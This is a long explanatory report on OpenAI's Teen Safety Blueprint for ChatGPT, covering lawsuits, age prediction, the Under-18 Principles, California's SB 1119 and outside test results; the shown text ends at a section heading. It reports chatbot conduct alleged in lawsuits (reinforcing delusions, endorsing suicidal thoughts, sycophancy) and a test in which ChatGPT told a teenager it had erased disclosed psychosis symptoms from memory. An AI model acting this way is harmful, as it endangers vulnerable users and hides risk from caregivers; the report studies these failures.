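# OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint: age prediction, under-18 rules and parental controls in ChatGPT

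## Why OpenAI wrote the Blueprint and what it commits to

The Teen Safety Blueprint is a short policy document that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, published on 6 November 2025. It describes how AI companies should treat users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* (2025), presented the document both as a plan the company was already carrying out in its own products and as "a practical starting point for policymakers".

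The plan has three parts. Age prediction uses account data and behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18. Stricter rules govern how the model answers minors. Parents get controls over a teen's account and are alerted when OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious risk. ChatGPT for Teens has combined all three in one product since August 2026.

### The lawsuits and inquiries

On 26 August 2025, ten weeks before the Blueprint appeared, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that year. They claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which holds a maker responsible for a defective product without proof of carelessness. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents alleged that OpenAI already had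 technology to block users seeking copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. The same day, OpenAI published a post listing safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how users reach emergency services. In its formal answer that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and pointed to Adam's misuse of the product.

Seven more suits followed in the month OpenAI published the Blueprint. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Most of the people in these cases were adults, so even a good policy for teenagers addresses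 only part of the litigation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court motion covering eight of the suits, of which five concern deaths and only two involve minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old surnamed Lacey.

The cases are still before the court. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of them in a single proceeding, and in August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. More families have joined since, including that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told the broadcaster KQED that ChatGPT had persuaded the boy that a character like his was bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), from 1 December,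 describes OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, put the number of coordinated suits at 33.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, also ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and limit the effects on children of chatbots that act as companions. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. Forty-two state attorneys general later wrote to several AI developers about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. They classed sycophantic and delusional outputs as "dark patterns", designs that undermine a person's ability to choose, in a passage quoted in *AB 2023* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis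 of a chatbot bill.

Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety to parents and others. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to find out whether users were children. These suits came months after the Blueprint, so they cannot have prompted it, but they show that publishing it did not satisfy these states.

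### Safety before privacy and freedom

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given the reasoning behind the document on 16 September 2025. The US Senate was holding a hearing on the mental-health risks of AI companions at the time, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will tighten ChatGPT safety rules for teens* (2025).

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) named three principles and admitted that they conflict. On privacy, he thinks the law should protect conversations with an AI as it protects those with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions such as threats to life. Freedom means letting adults use the product as they wish within broad limits. For teenagers, he puts safety ahead of both, arguing briefly that the technology is new and powerful and that minors need significant protection from it.

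Altman's examples show how the ranking affects teenagers, who lose some confidentiality and creative range in exchange for protection. Adults who ask for flirtatious talk or for help with a story in which a character dies by suicide should get it, but teenagers should not. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

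The teen rules also affect adults. To apply separate rules to teenagers, OpenAI has to estimate every user's age from how they use ChatGPT, and it sometimes asks for identity documents. Altman called the document requests a privacy compromise for adults but considered it worthwhile.

Age prediction also lets OpenAI loosen ChatGPT's rules for adults. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would allow "erotica for verified adults" as its age checks spread. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's legislature, objected that the news came less than a day after the technology industry had lobbied successfully against AB 1064, her bill on chatbots and children (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to sort users by age as well as a protective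 one, though that doesn't make the sorting a bad safeguard.

### The five commitments

The Blueprint turns Altman's ranking into five commitments, and OpenAI had not got equally far with all of them by 6 November 2025.

The first commitment is to identify which users are teenagers. In its launch post, OpenAI said it was "building toward" an age-prediction system. The protection in place at the time covered teenagers who gave their real age when they signed up, so a 15-year-old could avoid it by entering an adult's birth date. The rollout of age prediction began on 20 January 2026, the day OpenAI published *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

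Under the second commitment, companies apply special policies to users under 18. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) lists the main ones: no depictions of suicide or self-harm, no intimate or violent content, and no encouragement of dangerous stunts or harmful body ideals. MLex's *OpenAI sets out global ‘teen safety blueprint’ for AI providers, policy makers* (2025) adds that a chatbot should not answer in ways that make it a substitute for a therapist or a best friend. OpenAI had already strengthened some safeguards for younger users when the Blueprint came out, and the detailed rules for the model, the Under-18 Principles, followed a month later.

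The third commitment is that the company should default to the under-18 experience when it is unsure of a user's age. Because that doubt comes from the age estimate, the commitment could not take full effect before age prediction existed.

The fourth commitment, parental controls, was the most complete. OpenAI had launched the controls in the autumn, with notifications to parents. The fifth commitment asks companies to build well-being features that draw on current research about teenagers and AI. It is the hardest to check, because almost any feature with a study behind it would count, and OpenAI described the work as continuing.

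The Blueprint sets no accuracy target, deadline or outside audit. These omissions matter most for the third commitment. If one company treats a user as a minor whenever its system puts the chance at 10 per cent or more, and another waits until the chance passes 60 per cent, both can say that they default to the stricter version when in doubt. The second company will treat many more minors as adults (false negatives), while the first will treat many more adults as minors (false positives). The Blueprint does not specify which balance is acceptable or who should check.

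### A template for other countries

OpenAI called on all AI companies to take the same approach. It has also reissued the document for other countries, including a Japanese version in March 2026. In the foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Teen ChatGPT Users*, Kazuya Okubo, head of policy and partnership at OpenAI Japan, hopes it will encourage constructive discussion across society.

The European version, *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, differs from the original in that it is mostly about what lawmakers should impose. It has five pillars, and in most of the headings OpenAI calls on lawmakers to "require" age-appropriate experiences, "mandate" that providers identify and reduce risks to minors, or "stipulate" safeguards against manipulative outputs. OpenAI also asks for common standards on parental controls. In the first pillar, it asks policymakers to recognise the positive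 uses of AI and encourage its adoption in education, a request that serves its product as much as its young users. OpenAI also had a practical reason to act early in Europe. When the original Blueprint came out, Axios pointed out that the EU's Digital Services Act might soon bring stricter requirements and that companies would benefit from building in safety beforehand.

### What happened in California

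California already had one law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of 2025, which defines them as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. SB 243 required a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for all users. For users the operator knew to be minors, it also required a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have gone further and kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexually explicit exchanges. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

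The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, then planned a ballot initiative, and OpenAI prepared a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while the Common Sense version contained new bans. On 9 January 2026 the two merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), which drafted the joint text, the act would have required age assurance and parental controls, banned advertising aimed at children, and restricted emotional manipulation and simulated romance. It also provided for independent audits. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, hoped other states would copy it. If a news report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC is right, the deal meant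 dropping a clause in the Common Sense draft that would have let families sue AI companies. According to the same report, OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million on the campaign.

Other child-safety groups disliked the resulting measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter to lawmakers from two of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California. They objected that the measure protected children only against "severe harms", a definition that left out emotional distress, and would have exempted AI companies from other state laws. John Bennett, who directs the first group, also worried that once voters approve such a measure, changing it takes a two-thirds vote of the legislature, however fast the technology moves.

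By April 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media had paused the campaign. Legislators took up its framework in two bills. One of them, SB 1119, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it into law on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the bill, whose short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

SB 1119 covers the same ground as the Blueprint and in most places goes well beyond it. The enacted text, reproduced in *SB 1119* (2026) by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, requires companies to determine users' ages or give everyone the child protections. Companies must also assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and submit to independent audits, although the reports stay confidential. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours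 a day, with push notifications off, and only a parent can change those settings. The chatbot's memory of past conversations is also off by default, except for users 16 and over where the company has effective guardrails. Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

California's law on alerting parents is weaker than press accounts suggest. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But when a threat is credible and imminent, the statute requires the company either to notify a linked parent or to offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Once the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of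 the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable. Altman's promise in September 2025 was stricter than the statute, because he said OpenAI would try to contact the parents first and then the authorities.

### The dispute over voluntary standards

The best argument for a voluntary template is speed. When OpenAI published the Blueprint, Newsom had just vetoed the stricter bill, and the main duties of its replacement will take effect about twenty months after the Blueprint did. In the meantime, OpenAI has introduced age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens. A company's own rules can also apply wherever it operates, while SB 1119 covers chatbots available to users in California and would have done little for a boy in Lebanon. There may also be a political benefit, because a company that has already built an age-prediction system has less reason to fight a law that requires one. This could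 be part of why OpenAI opposed AB 1064 in 2025 and backed SB 1119 a year later. *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (O’Leary, 2026), a statement by OpenAI's head of global policy, lists the Blueprint among the preparatory steps.

The first argument against OpenAI concerns timing. It offered ChatGPT to people aged 13 and up when its only way of telling teenagers from adults was to ask. It didn't publish its reasoning on the subject until three weeks after the Raines sued. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, the youth-safety consultant Vaishnavi J (2025) counted three posts in two weeks.

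Critics can also point to what OpenAI has asked lawmakers for. Its own ballot initiative mostly restated the law, and the joint one would have been hard to strengthen later. Days before the final vote on SB 1119, legislators narrowed the situations in which families can sue, in the same week that Altman reportedly tried to reach Newsom. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relies on reporting by Politico, says that any part Altman played in the changes is unclear, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week. OpenAI's letter of support to the governor is firmer evidence. OpenAI (2026) names seven kinds of requirement that it supports, including age determination and independent audits, but not the families' right to sue or the default time limits. It also describes memory, which the law switches off by default for younger teenagers,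 as integral to a safe experience, and says it looks forward to chances to "improve key provisions" once the law is being put into practice.

OpenAI has the stronger argument on speed, since no statute would have produced those products sooner, but its critics have the stronger argument on accountability. The Blueprint left OpenAI to judge its own compliance. The company accepted outside audits two months later, in a text that Common Sense Media had drafted. SB 1119 includes a right to sue because legislators restored it after the January compromise had reportedly left it out.

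## How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Age prediction is meant to identify teenagers who sign up for ChatGPT with an adult's birth date. If it misses one, that teenager gets the adult version without the stricter under-18 rules.

### From the first signals to an appeal

The system estimates a user's age from data OpenAI holds about their account. When the rollout began in January 2026, OpenAI listed the user's stated age, how long the account had existed, the times of day when the user was usually active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

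Each of these signals is weak evidence alone. A parent may ask about algebra homework at four in the afternoon, and many adults have new accounts. A machine-learning model therefore combines the signals to estimate whether the account probably belongs to someone under 18. Neither the launch post nor the help page explains how much each signal counts, or how likely the model must think it is that a user is under 18 before OpenAI acts. OpenAI also adjusts the model based on what it learns from the rollout, so the mix of signals changes over time.

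The estimate can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may move into ChatGPT for Teens. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that teenagers don't have to do anything. Users can see their age category in the settings, but they can't edit their birth date there.

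An adult who wants to leave the teen version verifies their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If the user submits an ID, Persona reads the date of birth and checks that the selfie matches the photo. Users may cover the document number before uploading the ID. OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of the check. OpenAI receives neither, only a date of birth or "an age prediction". That wording suggests that a selfie alone produces a second estimate rather than proof. If so, the check would be least reliable for people close to 18.

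Once Persona has confirmed an adult's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. The adult won't be flagged again, but if a verified parent lets a child use the account, age prediction won't detect the child.

OpenAI can also wrongly decide that a teenager has turned 18. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* states that teenagers who get this notice too early can verify their age to correct it, so the safeguard depends on teenagers volunteering to stay under restrictions.

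The process assumes that the user has an account. The help page describes signals "linked to your account" but does not explain how OpenAI treats people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The Blueprint commits OpenAI to defaulting to the under-18 experience when in doubt, and these users would be the clearest candidates for that because they have no account history or stated age.

### The delay in the European Union

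In January OpenAI promised that age prediction would reach the EU "in the coming weeks". On 18 August the help page still carried the same sentence, as Notebookcheck pointed out, but by late November it had been removed. The page now has instructions for Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID. According to the page, verification will exempt Italian users from age prediction, which suggests that OpenAI is predicting ages in Italy.

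There is less evidence that the system is running in the rest of the EU. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, lists estimating a user's age as one of the purposes for which it may use personal data. This gives OpenAI a stated basis for running the system but does not confirm that the system is on in every member state.

### What a 12 per cent error rate means

The best-known figure on the system's accuracy came from the Wall Street Journal, not OpenAI. The newspaper reported in March 2026 that the system had classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says this error rate applied "at times", so it may have been higher or lower in other periods. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same figure without that qualification.

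Neither account specifies whether the rate covers all minors or only those whose age OpenAI had to predict. It is also unclear how OpenAI established the true ages. To count the minors it misses, a company needs users whose ages it already knows, and the easiest to find are teenagers who gave their real birth date. Teenagers who claimed to be adults may be harder to detect, because stated age is one of the signals.

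OpenAI's main posts on teenagers since then, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), describe age prediction but don't give an error rate.

According to The Decoder, about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If the system had to predict the age of every one of them and missed 12 per cent, it would treat about 12 million minors as adults.

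Twelve million is an upper bound if age prediction misses 12 per cent of the teenagers who give a false age, because those who state their true age don't need it. If half of the 100 million state their true age, prediction matters only for the other 50 million and misses 6 million of them. But if it misses 30 per cent of teenagers who give a false age, the number rises to 15 million.

The errors among adults are harder to estimate, because the reports on the Journal's findings don't include a rate for them. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and the system wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, 45 million adults are placed in the teen version. Adding the 88 million minors from the first calculation brings the total to 133 million flagged accounts, about a third of which belong to adults. If half of the minors stated their true age, the system flags only 44 million minors by prediction, and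 slightly more than half of the people it flags are adults.

Adults make up such a large share because they outnumber minors nine to one in this example, so even a small error rate among adults results in many misclassifications.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so OpenAI needs better signals to reduce both. A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult gets content meant for adults and may see advertising, which OpenAI says it does not show in accounts it has moved to the teen version. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses some features and has to show their face or a document to get them back.

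### A test with accounts registered to 19-year-olds

The most direct outside check of the system is *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment dated 7 October by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body that Common Sense Media launched in May 2026. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds' and then used them as young adolescents would. Over seven days they ran about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They asked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school coursework, and mentioned relying on their parents for lifts and permission.

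None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was a minor and sometimes gave the correct age, but the extra safeguards stayed off and nobody was asked to verify their age. The Youth AI Safety Institute worries that a parent who reads such a reply could reasonably conclude that the teen protections are on.

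The test supports only limited conclusions. A week-old account has almost no history, and two of OpenAI's signals are the account's age and how its use changes over time, so the system might have moved the accounts after a month. About 140 prompts a day is also unusual for a 13-year-old. All the testing was done from the San Francisco Bay Area, and a handful of accounts can't establish an error rate for millions of users.

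Still, the result would be unlikely if the system missed only 12 per cent of teenagers who lie about their age. If each account had an independent 12 per cent chance of being missed, three misses in a row would happen about twice in a thousand attempts. New accounts with a false adult age are probably much harder for the system to identify than the average minor's account. A teenager who wants to avoid the restrictions would create this kind of account.

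The shortness of the test doesn't excuse the result under OpenAI's own policy either. In January OpenAI wrote that it defaults to a safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. A new account whose owner registers as 19 and then claims to be 13 seems to fit that description. So either the system classified these users as adults with high confidence, which would be a serious error, or its confidence was low and OpenAI did not apply the default.

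It is also possible that OpenAI was not running age prediction on these accounts. The help page refers several times to "eligible" accounts without fully defining them, and the Institute has asked OpenAI which accounts age prediction covers and how quickly protections should start. Alternatively, the system may register only broad topics and ignore a plain statement of age. That would intrude less on users' privacy, but it would discard the strongest evidence available.

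### Adults in the teen version

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that OpenAI had placed some adult subscribers in the teen version, and that the problem began during tests in the months before the January launch. The article suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on subjects that interest teenagers may trigger a wrong estimate. It relies on users' complaints, which show that false positives happen, and gives no count of them.

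Much of the anger was about having to upload a selfie to correct a wrong age estimate. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for one. Some suspected OpenAI planned to require identification from everyone, and others feared it would train models on their pictures.

OpenAI replied that Persona handles and deletes the images, and that OpenAI never sees them. TechRadar described Persona as passing back only a yes or no, but according to the current help page, OpenAI may receive the user's date of birth. Users willing to stay in the teen version don't have to verify their age, although according to the page, some accounts may get a separate notice requiring verification by a deadline.

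The behavioural estimate affects far more people than the selfie does, because OpenAI has to examine the habits and conversation topics of adults too in order to find minors. Most of these adults will never get a notice about it. Users who object can write to the company's privacy address. They can also verify their age with Persona, which stops the predictions but requires them to hand over other personal data. OpenAI offers verification only to some accounts.

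Europeans have a firmer right to object, though it is unclear how far that right extends. Users can object under OpenAI's policy for Europe when the company processes their data on the basis of its "legitimate interests", a ground in European data-protection law that does not require consent. OpenAI relies on that ground for age-appropriate experiences only where no specific law requires them. Where a law does, OpenAI relies on the legal obligation instead, and the policy lists no right to object to processing on that basis.

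The best argument for inferring age from behaviour is that the obvious alternative would require many more adults to prove their age. The Institute recommends that OpenAI treat everyone as underage until they have verified that they are adults. This would stop a teenager from getting the adult version just by entering a false birth date. But in the worked example, all 900 million adults would have to show a face or an ID to use the full product, compared with the 45 million whom the current system wrongly flags. Whether the extra checks are justified depends on how many teenagers the current system misses, and OpenAI has not published that number.

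### How the planned adult mode raised the stakes

Age-prediction errors would have mattered more with "adult mode", the informal name for the erotic chats that Altman announced in October 2025. Each teenager mistaken for an adult could have gained access to sexual conversations. Adults mistaken for teenagers would have lost a feature that some of them wanted, which would have given OpenAI more reason to loosen the threshold.

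OpenAI could have avoided much of this by limiting adult mode to people who had passed an ID check, as Altman's phrase "verified adults" seemed to promise, but every interested adult would then have had to submit an identity document. According to Keegan's summary of the Journal's report, people inside the company worried that the age-estimation feature was imperfect and would probably let minors in.

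Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said in December that she expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Brings Age Prediction On ChatGPT To Reduce Exposure To Adult Content*. In January the company briefed its hand-picked council of advisers on well-being and AI. The advisers unanimously opposed the plan, arguing that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One adviser, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder adds that OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead regardless.

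Employees also had concerns, including compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme material. OpenAI was struggling to permit erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child sexual abuse or non-consensual sex. Age prediction was therefore only part of the difficulty, and even a perfect age check would not have addressed the advisers' concern about dependence, which applies to adults too.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites Financial Times reporting. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

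OpenAI does not appear to have ruled out adult mode permanently. In September, the Brazilian outlet Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content for everyone.

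## How ChatGPT is meant to answer teenagers, and how it does

ChatGPT is meant to answer teenagers differently from adults once OpenAI has classed their accounts as belonging to teenagers. The rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added a section on users aged 13 to 17, called the Under-18 Principles.

### The Under-18 Principles

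OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments. ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals. It should encourage offline relationships and point teenagers to people who can help them. It should treat them as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults. It should also be open about what they can expect from it.

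OpenAI wants ChatGPT to take extra care with suicide and self-harm, romantic or sexualised roleplay, graphic or explicit material, dangerous activities and substances, body image and disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In these conversations it should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to seek help offline. If the danger is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

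The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft and asked developers to be more protective of younger users. But in 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute compared accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old and detected no difference in language, complexity or topics.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, it tightened its rules on relationships, which already blocked romantic roleplay. According to OpenAI's summary of the update, ChatGPT should avoid romantic language and should not lead teenagers to rely on it emotionally or give the impression that it is conscious or has feelings. The revised section also rules out first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic. Under the same section, the model should take extra care not to "initiate relational framing", for example by calling itself the user's friend.

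### How the rules reach an answer

ChatGPT for Teens uses the same app and models as the adult version. According to the Institute, OpenAI adds settings, prompts, interface features and classifiers (programs that detect particular kinds of content) to teenagers' accounts. OpenAI applies the rules partly through the model's training and partly through safeguards outside the model.

OpenAI trains the model on additional safety data so that it declines romantic roleplay with minors, does not encourage age-restricted challenges and does not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Limits on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods are stricter for minors than for adults.

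If a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT to play their boyfriend on a first date, it should decline, but it can still talk with them about being nervous before a date. It can play the role for an adult, as long as the scene doesn't become erotic and the chat doesn't encourage the user to depend on ChatGPT.

The main system-level safeguard is a setting that makes ChatGPT more cautious about gore, risky viral challenges, roleplay and extreme dieting. It is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* warns that the setting does not guarantee an appropriate answer every time. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, safe search is also on by default for teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*.

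Reminders are a weaker safeguard. ChatGPT for Teens should suggest breaks during long use, but the Institute's testers saw only two such reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject may never get one. Another reminder directs teenagers who ask for finished homework to Study mode, which guides them through the problem with hints and questions. With Study mode off, this reminder appeared in 91 per cent of the Institute's 80 runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80, compared with about 80 per cent before the launch.

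### OpenAI's first under-18 scores

OpenAI published its first scores for answers to minors on 6 August 2026, in the system card (a safety report) for two updated models. GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for Plus and Pro subscribers, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna replaced it for free users.

The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) measure "not_unsafe", the share of test answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A score of 1 means no answer broke those policies. Language models grade the answers, according to an earlier description of the measure in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

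OpenAI made the test cases hard because its models had come close to perfect scores on its older, easier tests, which were no longer useful for comparing them. The under-18 tests draw on some of the most challenging examples from real use of ChatGPT, including adversarial ones. A score of 0.8 on eating disorders therefore doesn't mean that one in five teenagers who ask about food gets an unsafe answer.

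| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The share of unsafe answers on eating disorders fell from about 37 per cent with the June model to 19 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also roughly halved for age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Sol did worse only on emotional reliance, the subject of new rules that OpenAI announced twelve days later.

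OpenAI adds that none of the differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain them. That is surprising for a rise of 17 percentage points. If OpenAI compared two independent sets of answers, a rise that large would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold only if each set had about 50 answers or fewer. Either the eating-disorder test is very small or OpenAI worded the statement loosely, but the card does not give the number of test cases. Until OpenAI publishes it, the improvement is encouraging but not established.

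The same card contains a worse result on self-harm, from a test that covers users of all ages. Simulated users hold long conversations with the model and adapt to its answers, and OpenAI grades every reply. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, a statistically significant drop from the June model's 0.967. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable answers in experiments with live users and would look into the discrepancy. The result matters for teenagers in crisis because their conversations can also run long.

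Later models did better. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI had included the under-18 training in Astra's post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of data. GPT-6 Sol, added to the card on 22 September, also beat its predecessor in all six. GPT-6 Luna improved in five and did worse on self-harm, though not by a statistically significant amount. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across system cards because its tests and graders change.

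### How ChatGPT answered teenagers in crisis

The Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. The first round lasted from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September. Testers used accounts registered to teenagers, some linked to a parent's account, and repeated the same prompts in both rounds.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable Risk", the Institute's worst rating. The Institute bases its ratings on how severe and how likely each harm is, rather than on an average, and treats five severe harms as red lines. ChatGPT fell short of the required 95 per cent detection rate on three of them: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and impaired reality (which covers psychosis and mania).

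The crisis results come from 390 mental-health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that the answers to 201 of these should include a crisis resource, and testers recorded what each answer offered.

| Share of answers to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
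| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77 to 74 per cent amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline mentions is less likely to be chance, but it varied widely by topic. Mentions fell from 63 to 3 per cent of answers on depression and from 64 to 32 per cent on psychosis. On suicide and self-harm they fell from 88 to 77 per cent, although the share of answers with some resource stayed at 88 per cent. On substance use, hotline mentions rose from 4 to 58 per cent.

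For a depressed teenager, a referral to a doctor may be more useful than a hotline. But across all prompts, more than a quarter of the answers offered no resource of any kind. The increase in advice to tell a trusted adult fits OpenAI's training, and it will be good advice for many teenagers. It helps less when the adults at home are part of the problem, which is one reason to name an outside service as well.

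ChatGPT also asked fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts contained one, usually to check whether the teenager was safe or had symptoms that needed urgent care. Afterwards, only 13 per cent of answers did. The share of answers with urgent wording, such as advice to call emergency services immediately, fell from 88 to 78 per cent.

The Institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the content of ChatGPT's answers sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. In a series of prompts about an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to support food restriction or help hide the behaviour from a parent, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the teenager to see a paediatrician. Across the tests, it generally gave no instructions for self-harm.

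Younger users may have struggled to follow some of these answers, though. The answers were about half as long as before but used more clinical vocabulary. The Institute measured their reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade needed to read a text. On matched prompts, the level rose from 8.1 to 9.7. It averaged 11 across all the answers after the launch, which is too high for many 13-year-olds.

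One failure went directly against the Model Spec's Under-18 Principles, under which the assistant should not help minors hide symptoms from a caregiver they trust. A tester described symptoms associated with psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget the conversation. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but also recommended speaking to an adult.

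### Roleplay and friend-like language

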